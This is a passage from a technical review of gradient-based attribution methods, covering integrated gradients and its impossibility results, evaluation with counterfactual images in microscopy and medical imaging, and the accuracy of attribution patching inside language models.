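These theorems do prove uniqueness, but they are only as persuasive as their requirements. The fixed split in the last row concerns functions such as x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂. When both features rise from 0 to 2, IG gives x₁ a hundred times as much credit as x₂, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides the credit equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal division naive, but there is a case for it, because the output is zero if either feature stays at zero. They concede that the proportionality rule in the second row looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining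 a network, and that a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist. None of the requirements concerns whether the inputs along the line are realistic, so the theorems do not rule out the double exposures.

### A finished change and the next small one

A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* seems to make IG useless. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can tell from a feature's score how the output behaves near the input, for example whether raising the feature a little would raise the output. They consider methods that satisfy completeness and, for a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, score each feature from its own function alone. These include IG and SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value.

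If a single feature goes from 0 to 1, completeness requires its score to be f(1) − f(0). A function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 gives the feature a score of 1, and so does one that climbs from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls steadily to 1. But at the end point, the first function has slope 1 and the second has slope −2.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. For any score and any behaviour within a small interval around the input, some model has both, provided that the start point lies outside the interval and the class of models is flexible enough to bend there, as ReLU networks are. So if a rule uses only the score to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, its worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The plain gradient, by contrast, always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature if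 the interval is small enough.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the functions axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. They found that, under mild conditions on the reference data, the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. In experiments with trained networks on eight data sets, using IG and SHAP to tell whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it, worked little better than guessing. Local methods such as the gradient sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images all the methods were close to chance.

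Sarpong and Commey describe this result as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, but the theorem proves something narrower. It concerns inferring from a score what a further change at the input would do, whereas IG divides a change that has already taken place among the features. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* explains completeness this way, as "a complete accounting" of the change in the function's value. On this reading, the one-feature example is not a problem for IG, because the output rose by 1 in both cases and only that feature changed.

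But people may also want to know what would have happened if one feature had kept its old value, and this defence does not cover that question. For example, x₁·x₂ and min(1, x₁ + x₂) both rise from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and IG gives each feature ½ in both cases. Yet setting x₁ back to 0 lowers the first output to 0, because it needs both features, and leaves the second at 1, because it needs only one. The IG scores cannot distinguish these cases, but running the model once more, on (0, 1), can. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly.

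## Tests on pairs of real and counterfactual images

Two photographs from different classes usually differ in almost every pixel, and most of those differences have nothing to do with the class. Counterfactual images, which are images altered so that the classifier assigns them to another class, reduce this problem. Ideally, a counterfactual keeps the original's background, lighting and orientation and changes only what matters for the classification. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) uses such pairs to compare several attribution methods, including IG and gradient × difference.

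### How the pairs were made

Eckstein and colleagues made the counterfactuals with cycle-GANs, image generators that learn to translate between two classes without matched examples. They trained one for each pair of classes, independently of the classifier they wanted to explain. After translating a real image of class i into class j, they kept the result only if the classifier gave class j a probability of at least 0.8.

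They used four data sets:

- MNIST contains handwritten digits.
- Synapses contains electron microscope images of synapses in fly brains. The class is the neurotransmitter (chemical messenger) that the synapse releases, one of six. Human experts can't tell this from the images, but a neural network can.
- Disc-A contains synthetic images with one to six triangles. The two classes are odd and even numbers of triangles.
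- Disc-B contains synthetic images that each show two of three shapes. The class is the missing shape.

A probability of 0.8 is not a very confident "yes", because the slope of a sigmoid there is still 0.16, almost two thirds of its maximum. Many of the counterfactuals may have scored much higher, but Eckstein and colleagues don't report how the probabilities were distributed. For the real images, they required only that the classifier choose class i.

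### One gradient or many

Write x_R for the real image, x_C for the counterfactual and f_j for the classifier's output for class j. The one-gradient method gives pixel k the score

| ∂f_j/∂x_k (at x_C) · (x_C − x_R)_k |

This is the absolute value of gradient × difference, with the real image as the start point and the counterfactual as the end point. The gradient comes from the end point, where the classifier is saying "yes" to class j. For IG, the score is

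(x_C − x_R)_k × ∫₀¹ ∂f_j/∂x_k (at x_R + t(x_C − x_R)) dt

Eckstein and colleagues call these methods "discriminative" because they compare the image with a counterfactual instead of with an all-zero image. They adapted DeepLIFT in the same way.

It is unclear whether they differentiated probabilities or logits. They define f as a list of probabilities, but the classifiers they describe end in a linear layer, which outputs logits. *Discriminative Attribution from Paired Images* (Eckstein, Bukhari and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to six data sets. Its code and data page, *DAPI*, still lists the one-gradient method but doesn't specify which output was differentiated either. The choice between probabilities and logits could affect the rankings, because a single class's logit doesn't reflect a pixel's effect on the other classes.

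### Scoring a map by pasting pixels back

A good attribution map should identify a small part of the image that accounts for the change of class. Eckstein and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Take the pixels with the highest attribution scores.
2. Copy them from the real image into the counterfactual, which gives a hybrid image.
3. Measure how far the probability of the original class i has risen above its value for the counterfactual.
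4. Repeat with more and more pixels, plot the rise against the share of the image copied, and take the area under the curve.

The result lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. A map that restores the full probability after a tenth of the pixels scores around 0.9 or more, while a random map scores about 0.5.

This score uses only the order of the features, and output saturation doesn't change that order when there is only one gradient. The score can therefore be the same for two methods that estimate very different total changes. In the spam filter example, we can treat email b, the spam, as the counterfactual of email a and copy a's features back into b. Restoring the number of links first raises the probability of "not spam" from 0.007 to 0.953, and then restoring the capitalised words raises it to 0.993. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.72, while starting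 with the capitalised words would give only 0.27. Gradient × difference and IG both rank links first, so both score 0.72, even though gradient × difference estimates a total change of 0.066 and IG gets the correct 0.987.

Internal saturation, however, can change the order. In the earlier example, the logit was flat in x₁ at the end point, so the gradient there ranked x₂ first. Pasting x₂ first would score 0.25, compared with 0.75 for pasting x₁ first.

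Eckstein and colleagues don't check whether the pixels' scores add up to the actual change in f_j. Their one-gradient formula also takes an absolute value, which removes the signs needed for that sum.

### The synapse images separate the methods

These scores are for VGG-type classifiers, an older design for image recognition. The "pixel difference" map ranks pixels by how much the generator changed them, without using the classifier.

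| Data set | IG | DeepLIFT | One gradient | Pixel difference | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Disc-A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Disc-B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

On three of the data sets, the pixel difference does at least as well as IG, which leaves little room for a better gradient to help. All the methods multiply by the difference between the images, so a pixel that the generator did not change scores zero whatever its gradient. If the generator changes little besides the relevant strokes or shapes, the difference alone is already a good map. Results with another type of network, a ResNet, were similar. On MNIST, IG scored 0.82, one gradient 0.81 and the pixel difference 0.83, and on Disc-B all three scored 0.98.

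On the synapse images, a single gradient improves on the pixel difference by only 0.02, compared with 0.12 for IG and 0.16 for DeepLIFT. If the log-odds had changed linearly between the two images, a single gradient would have split the change among the pixels in the same proportions as IG. The gap of 0.10 therefore suggests that the gradient's direction changes between the images. Differentiating the logit instead of the probability would not fix this. But the scores don't show whether the gradient was close to zero at the counterfactual or merely pointed in an unrepresentative direction.

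Taking the absolute value of the single gradient may also explain part of the gap. IG keeps the sign, so a pixel that counts strongly against class j would rank last under IG but near the top with one gradient.

Averaging gradients helped only with a counterfactual reference. When Eckstein and colleagues used the ordinary versions of the methods, which take an all-zero image as the reference, IG scored 0.77, 0.56, 0.69 and 0.48 on the four data sets, in the order of the table. Gradient × input did as well or better on each, with 0.77, 0.61, 0.72 and 0.60. The ordinary methods explain how an image differs from a blank one, not from an image of another class, so these low scores are not necessarily errors. DeepLIFT gained most from the switch to a counterfactual reference on the synapse images, where its score rose from 0.43, barely better than random, to 0.79.

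The best method on both synthetic data sets, a version of GradCAM, also used just one gradient. It multiplies the gradient by the difference in activations at a late layer and projects the result back onto the image. It scored 0.95 on Disc-A and Disc-B, but only 0.73 on MNIST and 0.62 on the synapse images. One possible reason for its success is that few layers remain between that layer and the output, so a single gradient misses less of the nonlinearity. Another is that GradCAM's maps are coarse and tend to cover whole shapes. A finer map may select only half a triangle for pasting, and it isn't clear whether a classifier that sorts images by odd and even numbers should count it.

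### From fly synapses to QuAC

Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) used the method in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* to find out what their network had learned about synapses. The network identified the right neurotransmitter for 87% of individual synapses. Ordinary attribution maps did not help explain how, because the areas they highlighted were too large and varied too much. The team therefore made counterfactual pairs and used DeepLIFT, with the counterfactual as the reference, to find a small region that would restore the original class when pasted back.

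In these pairs, they found at least one visible difference between any two neurotransmitters. They accepted a difference only if it appeared in both directions. For example, translating a GABA synapse into an acetylcholine synapse made the cleft (the gap between the two cells) brighter, and the reverse translation made it darker. Annotators who did not know the predicted class then marked structures in 222 of the original images. The measurements confirmed that acetylcholine synapses have brighter clefts than GABA and glutamate synapses, and that vesicles (the sacs that hold the neurotransmitter) are larger in glutamate synapses than in GABA synapses.

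This is good evidence that the generator did not invent these differences. It is weaker evidence for DeepLIFT, because much of the information came from comparing the two images. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) points out that locating the influential pixels does not reveal which visual concepts they represent. For example, a map can mark the cleft, but a reader has to compare the two images to see that it has become brighter.

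In December 2024, Adjavon and four co-authors, including Eckstein, published a successor called quantitative attribution with counterfactuals (QuAC). Like its predecessor, it trains a generator, compares the two images and scores the result. According to the developers' summary, Funke Lab's *QuAC*, they tested the method on the synapse images and on synthetic images of cells with different levels of protein aggregation, for which the true differences between the classes are known.

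The QuAC software seems to have dropped the one-gradient method. The example results in Funke Lab's *Scoring attributions using QuAC* include only DeepLIFT and IG with counterfactual references, the two best methods on the synapse images in 2021. The guide doesn't explain the choice. Funke Lab's tutorial *Discriminative attribution from Counterfactuals* explains that QuAC doesn't just use the pixel difference because the generator may change regions unnecessarily, and the classifier can help identify which changes were necessary.

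QuAC's scores are less useful for comparing methods than the 2021 results. Funke Lab's *Interacting with QuAC results* explains that the software can keep only the best-scoring method's result for each image, and users can then select only the highest-scoring images. This is a sensible way to find clear examples to show a biologist, but they will look better than typical ones.

### Counterfactual references in medical images

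Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to medical images in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They generated a healthy version of an image that shows a disease and used that version as the reference for IG.

A black reference can be particularly misleading in medicine. Manometry records pressure in the oesophagus as an image, and the sign of disease may be the absence of normal pressure, which appears as low pixel values. With a black reference, these pixels get almost no attribution, like those of the black camera, although they are the ones a doctor would want to examine.

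Geiger and colleagues first consider a perfect counterfactual, c, which differs from the patient's image x only in the pixels responsible for the diagnosis. They prove that IG then gives every other pixel a score of zero. This is reassuring, but gradient × difference, which uses a single gradient, also gives unchanged pixels a score of zero. The result therefore doesn't favour IG, whose advantage is completeness.

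Real counterfactuals are imperfect, so Geiger and colleagues also prove a bound for any other reference r:

‖IG(x, r) − IG(x, c)‖ ≤ (½·L·‖x − c‖ + G)·‖r − c‖

L is again the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance, and G bounds the size of the partial derivatives. Replacing c with r changes each pixel's difference from the reference, which can alter the map by at most G·‖r − c‖. It also moves the line along which IG averages the gradient. The points on that line move by half of ‖r − c‖ on average, so the average gradient changes by at most ½·L·‖r − c‖, and multiplying by the difference x − c gives the other term.

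A reference closer to the perfect counterfactual therefore has a smaller worst-case error, though its actual error may still be larger. The bound also doesn't show whether averaging is worthwhile. With a single gradient at x instead, changing the reference would alter the map by at most G·‖r − c‖, which is an even tighter bound. But if that gradient is zero, the map is blank for every reference, which makes it stable but useless.

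The experiments covered manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans. Geiger and colleagues generated counterfactuals in two ways. The first used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses the image to a short code, and adjusted that code until the classifier's output moved towards "healthy". The second used a diffusion model to add noise to the image and then remove it while steering the result towards a healthy image, without using the classifier. The table shows the share of each map's attribution that fell outside the area annotated as diseased, so lower is better.

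| Attribution map | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG from an all-zero image | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| IG from a blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| IG from a random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| IG from a VAE counterfactual | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| IG from a diffusion counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Pixel difference, VAE | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Pixel difference, diffusion | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

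The counterfactuals generally make better references than the alternatives, although on the chest X-rays the VAE's counterfactuals do no better than a blurred copy. A random healthy image does much worse than a healthy version of the same patient's image, presumably because it also differs in anatomy. IG² constructs its own path towards another class and did well on ordinary photographs, but on the three data sets here it put 0.88, 0.96 and 0.91 of its attribution outside the annotated areas, more in each case than IG from an all-zero image.

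The pixel difference did far worse than IG, unlike on MNIST and the Disc images. Geiger and colleagues explain that an imperfect counterfactual differs from the original all over the image, and that IG gives less weight to differences the classifier is insensitive to. The synapse results fit this explanation. But the team didn't test gradient × difference, so it is unknown whether one gradient would have been enough to filter out the irrelevant changes.

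Overlap with the annotated area also measures how well a map agrees with medical knowledge, not how well it shows what the classifier used. Even the best map for the brain scans places 60% of its attribution outside that area, and some of that 60% may correctly mark other parts of the image that the classifier relies on.

Geiger and colleagues tried tests that replace the highest-ranked pixels and measure the drop in the classifier's confidence. To check these tests, they took the map from the all-zero reference and erased everything outside the diseased area. If the tests measured medical relevance, this map should have done well, but it didn't on any of the three data sets. Either the classifier was using information from elsewhere in the image, or its confidence fell because the replaced pixels made the images unnatural. The experiment couldn't distinguish the two, so they decided not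 to rely on such tests.

### Generator failures and unnatural hybrids

The same doubt applies, though less strongly, to the hybrid images of Eckstein and colleagues, who paste in pixels from a matching image instead of black or random ones, close small gaps in the pasted area, and blur its edges. But the original and the counterfactual may differ in brightness or texture, and a patch of one inside the other can still be unlike anything in the training data.

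Both studies also depend on the generator. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, warn that changing pixels directly by following the classifier's gradient tends to produce adversarial examples, which change the classification without visibly changing the content. They instead adjust a compressed code of the image, from which a generator reconstructs the picture. In one example, a classifier gave a handwritten 6 only a 0.15 probability of being a 6. Encoding and reconstructing the image alone raised this to 0.27. An attribution map that compared the original with the final counterfactual would also have to account for this accidental increase.

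Filtering out failed translations introduces a selection effect. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that the images their generators translate successfully may not be representative. They also acknowledge that a generator may reproduce only part of the variety in a class, so that some features the classifier uses never appear in the pairs. The images that are hardest to translate may have the strongest evidence for their original class. In that case, the filter would remove many of the confident answers for which a single gradient is most likely to fail.

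The method also takes a lot of computing when there are many classes. Eckstein and colleagues trained 64 cycle-GANs for about five days each, or 320 days on one graphics card. A classifier with 1,000 classes would need 499,500 cycle-GANs to cover every pair, and many pairs would not work. Eckstein and colleagues note, for example, that a cycle-GAN is unlikely to meaningfully turn a mouse into a tree.

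## Tests inside language models, comparing two prompts

Nobody knows the correct attribution score for a pixel, so researchers had to judge the maps indirectly in the image tests. Inside a language model, they can test the gradient more directly by changing one internal activation, rerunning the rest of the model, and comparing the measured change in output with the change the gradient predicted.

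### Patching one activation

A good language model continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the model continues with "John" instead. If M is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", M is positive for the first prompt, a "yes" to Mary, and negative for the second, a "no".

Activation patching measures which components of the model carry this difference:

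1. Run the model on both prompts and store every component's activation.
2. Run it on the start prompt again, but replace one component's activation a with its value b from the end prompt.
3. Let the later layers recompute, and record the change in M.

The components are often single neurons or attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Testing every head takes one extra run per head for each pair of prompts, which is 144 runs for GPT-2 Small and 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one backward pass. Each estimate is ∇M·δ, where δ = b − a is the component's change between the prompts. The remainder for each component is its measured effect minus this estimate.

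Replacing one head's activation usually changes the output much less than replacing the whole prompt, so most of these tests involve a smaller change than going from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". The errors can still be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated and measured effects of connections between components and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27).

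The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, which is low mostly because the scores are scattered. The paper takes the slope as a sign that the estimates are about twice too large, but the slope alone doesn't show this. It equals the correlation, here √0.27 = 0.52, times the ratio between the spreads of the two sets of scores, so the spreads must be almost equal. For one extreme connection, however, the paper followed M from one activation to the other and found a curve that starts steeply and then levels off, so the gradient at the start did overestimate the effect.

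### How much of the error comes from the final softmax?

The choice of M determines which kind of saturation can cause an error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* uses a difference between two logits, which the softmax does not affect, so its errors must arise inside the network. Zhang and colleagues use a logit difference for the name task and a probability difference for some others. They found the nearly flat ends on one connection in the name task, so internal saturation is the more likely cause. In its main tests, *When Attribution Patching Lies* uses the log-probability of the correct word, which flattens at a confident "yes".

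Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how nonlinear the last step before the logits is. They copied the model's state after the final layer, at the position where it predicts the next word, from one prompt's run into the other's. In most models, only a normalisation step and a linear layer follow, so this patch reproduces the entire change in the logit difference. They also made a first-order estimate of the change, using the gradient halfway between the two states. Across thirteen models, the median error of this estimate ranged from 0.05% to 3.8% of the true change. These figures use averages over each task's prompt pairs, so some errors may have cancelled.

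One gradient is therefore nearly enough to explain a complete change of answer if the features are the numbers in the final state and the output is a logit difference. That explanation does not show which words or earlier components produced the final state. Any serious flatness in the logit difference must arise in the computation that produces that state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also compared the halfway gradient with gradients at the base point, where each comparison starts. Their test sets contain every pair in both directions, so the base-point estimates average the slopes at the two ends of the line. Averaging the ends is the trapezoid rule, and using the middle is the midpoint rule. If g is the output along the line and g‴ is its third derivative, the errors of the two rules are approximately g‴/12 and −g‴/24 respectively, so the midpoint error should have the opposite sign and half the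 size. The signs differed in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio of the errors was −0.52.

This ratio is itself evidence that the curves were gentle, because the formulas ignore higher derivatives. For the sigmoid, the ratio is close to −½ only when the two logits are close together:

| Logits | True change in probability | Estimate from the ends | Estimate from the midpoint | Midpoint error / end error |
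|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.462 | 0.393 | 0.500 | −0.55 |
| −6 and 6 | 0.995 | 0.030 | 3.00 | −2.08 |

Evaluating the gradient at the midpoint reduces the error with little extra computation when the output curves gently, but increases the error when the output is flat at both ends.

The fourteenth model, Gemma-2-9B, fits the theory less well. It passes each final logit o through 30·tanh(o/30), which keeps the result between −30 and 30. This function flattens at both ends, like a sigmoid. Its slope is 1 − (c/30)², where c is the capped logit, so the slope is 0.56 at c = 20 and 0.13 at c = 28. When Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the cap, most of the difference from the other models disappeared. In a model with such a cap, the output logits already include some saturation, which can be avoided by differentiating o instead.

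*When Attribution Patching Lies* tested how the choice of output affects the error of attribution patching, using 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M. The error was 40.9% for both the probability and the log-probability, 38.9% for a logit difference and 33.3% for the plain logit. Most of the error therefore remained for the two logit outputs, which don't involve the softmax. But the identical figures for probability and log-probability indicate that the patches were small, because those two errors differ greatly when the probability goes from near 0 to near 1.

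### Saturated attention

The network also uses a softmax in each attention head. The head scores each position in the text by comparing that position's key vector with the current position's query vector. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head takes a weighted sum of information from the positions. *AtP* found that attribution patching can miss important queries and keys when this softmax is saturated on one or both prompts.

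Suppose a head chooses between two positions, "Mary" and "John". Its weight on "Mary" is then the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. If patching the query moves that difference from −6 to 6, the weight rises by 0.995, but the estimate from the starting gradient is 0.030. If M rises by 4 when the weight goes from 0 to 1, the true effect of the patch is 3.98 and the estimate is 0.12. Using a logit difference for M doesn't help, because the sigmoid that is flat at the starting point is in an earlier layer.

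*AtP* corrects the error by recomputing the attention weights with the new query or key and using a gradient only for what comes after them. In the example, multiplying the exact change of 0.995 by the slope of 4 gives 3.98. This takes little extra compute because only the softmax has to run again, not the rest of the network. If a later layer is also saturated, the error from that layer remains.

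Large effects that nearly cancel can also cause false negatives. Suppose a component raises M by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer. Its total effect is 0.5, but if the gradient underestimates the direct part by 10%, the estimated total effect is zero. This can happen without saturation, so a near-zero score doesn't prove the gradient was flat.

### Correcting the estimate with the second derivative

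*When Attribution Patching Lies* adds the second-order Taylor term to the estimate:

∇M·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of M with respect to the component's activation. δᵀHδ can be computed without the full table. The first backward pass gives ∇M, differentiating its dot product with δ gives Hδ, and the dot product of Hδ with δ is δᵀHδ. For large changes, the paper divides the path into K equal steps and applies the second-order formula at the start of each. If the curvature changes gradually, K steps reduce the error bound by a factor of K².

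The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. In the Greater-Than task, the model must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year. In the facts task, it must complete factual statements.

| Model and task | One gradient | One correction | Five steps | IG, ten points |
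|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.4% | 0.6% | not run | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

One correction usually helps, but on Pythia-410M it more than doubled the error because the changes in activation were too large for a single step. Adding a second-order term also increases the error for the sigmoid between −1 and 1. The true rise is 0.462, the gradient at the start predicts 0.393, and the second-order term raises the prediction to 0.575. Between −6 and 6, five steps give an estimate of 0.991, close to the true rise of 0.995.

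The five-step method takes ten backward passes, the same number as IG with ten points. The paper compared the two methods with ten passes each on nine tasks. They were statistically tied on seven, and the five-step method did better on the other two. Running ten-point IG separately for each head in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 days of GPU time per task, because it requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt.

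Some of the remaining errors are hard to attribute to curvature. When IG moves only one head's activation, completeness guarantees that its total approaches the measured effect as the number of points grows. But on Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.3% with 10 points to 18.5% with 35. On the facts task in Gemma-2-2B, the error stopped falling at about 41% for both IG and the five-step method. The estimates and the measurements may differ in some other way, in which case these figures overstate the error that curvature causes.

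The correction can still help identify an important component. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (counting from zero) detects repeated words, which matters for the name task because the right answer is the name that occurs only once. Its measured effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. The single-gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head up to 12th, though the estimate was still only about half the measured effect.

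### A neuron's own nonlinearity

*When Attribution Patching Lies* argues that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component itself. This is plausible for attention heads, since the paper patches their outputs, but its results for neurons suggest otherwise. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when the patch replaced a neuron's input and 4.3% when it replaced the neuron's output. The two patches differ only in whether they pass through the neuron's activation function, so that function must cause most of the error.

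As evidence against this, the paper reports that the activation function's second derivative, f″(z), hardly correlates with the curvature of M, and that adding ½·f″(z)·δ² produces errors above 750%. But by the chain rule, the function's contribution to the curvature of M is f″(z) times the rate at which M changes with the neuron's output. The formula leaves out that rate, so its large errors don't show that the neuron's own curvature is unimportant.

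A comparison with other repairs on Pythia-410M also reflects the difference between heads and neurons. The costs are relative to ordinary attribution patching:

| Method | Median error, head outputs | Median error, neuron inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% | 1 |
| Correction from *AtP* | 2.9% | 33.8% | 1 |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% | 1 |
| Second-order correction | 1.0% | 11.7% | 3 |

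GIM changes the backward pass through the attention softmax to remove a term that makes scores systematically too small. It did reasonably well here, but on the names task in GPT-2 it raised the error for the top five heads from 18.1% to 54.7%. Its developers designed it to find connections that together reproduce a behaviour, not to estimate each head's effect. The test also puts the correction from *AtP* at a disadvantage, because saturated attention mainly affects patches to queries and keys, and this test patched neither.

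RelP, another alternative, replaces gradients with the propagation coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation. The paper left it out of the comparison because RelP scores different units.

### A warning score and its blind spots

Since the second-order term is available, one can use its size as a warning. *When Attribution Patching Lies* defines a reliability score

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|∇M·δ|)

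which is the second-order term divided by the first-order estimate. Despite its name, a high score means that the estimate is unreliable. The paper recommends a second look at components with a score above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3.

For a sigmoid between −L and L, the score simplifies to L·tanh(L/2). It reaches the 0.3 threshold at L ≈ 0.8, where the gradient still recovers 90% of the true change, so the threshold is strict enough for this function. For the ±6 pair, the score is about 6, so it can detect a failure that one correction cannot fix.

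The score gives no useful warning when the first and second derivatives are both zero. For max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2), the earlier example with two flat ends, the score at x = 0 is 0/0. The paper's rule flags every component whose first-order estimate is exactly zero, but this includes components that have no effect. If we add a slight slope, 0.01·x, the estimate for a step from 0 to 3 becomes 0.03, while the true change is 1.03. The score becomes 0, which marks the estimate as trustworthy.

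Smooth functions can cause the same problem when a component affects the output along more than one path. Suppose one path contributes a linear 0.5 and another goes through a sigmoid whose input moves from −10 to 10. The true change is 1.5. The gradient at the start predicts 0.501, and the second-order term is only 0.009, so the score is 0.02. The linear path keeps the score low even though the gradient misses nearly all of the sigmoid's contribution. Taking several steps would reveal that contribution, but a user who trusts the score would see no reason to take them.

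In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. This flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. A randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is a reasonable way to decide where to use more computation, but estimates below the threshold can still be badly off.

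### Scoring connections along a path

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that is enough to produce a behaviour. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the first-order estimate to every connection. EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average of gradients along a straight line. One version moves all the activations at once, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of connections. But each score then includes the effects of other components changing at the same time, unlike IG on one head at a time, which estimates the effect that activation patching measures.

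Zhang and colleagues argue that averaging wastes computation on flat stretches, such as those at both ends of the line they examined. Their method, EAP-GP, follows a path that depends on the model. At each step, it finds the direction in which changing the activation would most quickly bring the model's output closer to its output with the end activation, then moves a fixed distance that way. It then averages the gradients of M at the points it visited and multiplies the average by the total difference vector.

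This last step gives up completeness. On a curved path, the scores would add up to the change in M only if each gradient were multiplied by the movement in its own step. The update rule also doesn't ensure that the path reaches the end activation. If the model's whole output is flat at the start, the direction comes from a gradient close to zero, and the method scales that gradient up to full length, along with any noise in it. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why results sometimes got worse with more than five steps.

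They judged the methods by faithfulness. They kept the highest-scoring 2.5% of GPT-2's 32,491 connections, gave all the others their values from the altered prompt, and measured how much of the model's original performance remained:

| Method | Names | Greater-Than | Computing time, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (one gradient) | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 seconds |
| EAP-IG (five points) | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 seconds |
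| EAP-GP (five points) | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 seconds |

The adaptive path helped a great deal on the name task but very little on Greater-Than, where nearly everything could already be found with one gradient. On a gender-stereotype task, it raised faithfulness only from EAP-IG's 90.8% to 92.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these two tasks depend on direct associations, while the name task depends on several steps of reasoning. They did not test this explanation, for example by measuring whether the gradients were less flat on the easier tasks.

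Greater-Than also differs from the name task in its output, which Zhang and colleagues measure as a probability difference. The good result with one gradient shows that output saturation does not always spoil a ranking, and faithfulness depends only on which connections rank highest.

Researchers had earlier worked out a circuit for the name task by hand. The three methods' circuits matched it about equally well, even though EAP-GP's was much more faithful. The handmade circuit may be a poor standard, because the role of some of its components is ambiguous. On Greater-Than, where the handmade circuit is clearer, EAP-GP's circuit matched it better than the others did.

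### Where one gradient worked and where it failed

In several tests, attribution patching needed no correction. The median error over all attention heads was between 4% and 8% in GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. On the name task in GPT-2, one gradient identified 19 of the 20 most important heads, even though it gave the wrong size for some effects.

The low 7.4% error for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than deserves less weight than the other figures. *When Attribution Patching Lies* left the five-step and IG results for this task blank because the task requires patching a single token, and Gemma splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens. It is unclear how the one-gradient result avoided this problem.

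In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found that the same method can succeed in one model and fail in another. They studied two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instruction, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched activations in the layers that generate the movements. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5.

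The worst errors in π0.5 came from altered directions. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were negative and at least 38 times as large in magnitude. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation as a possible cause. Leaving these cases out raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.097, so altered directions were not the only problem.

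Their output is a training loss, the squared difference between the predicted movement and a recorded one, so it is curved even if the network is linear. This curvature can't explain the negative effects, because it can only make the true change higher than the first-order estimate. If a patch changed the prediction linearly, so that its difference from the target went from u to u + d, the loss would change by 2u·d + ‖d‖², while the first-order estimate would be 2u·d. In those four layers the true change was much lower than the estimate, so the estimate's error must come from nonlinearity inside the network. The experiment doesn't show whether that nonlinearity was saturation.

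### Measuring a few effects to correct the others

When derivatives are unreliable, one can measure some effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates for the others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* does this with a method called Guided-AP, which relies on the observation that the remainders of different components on the same prompt often have the same sign.

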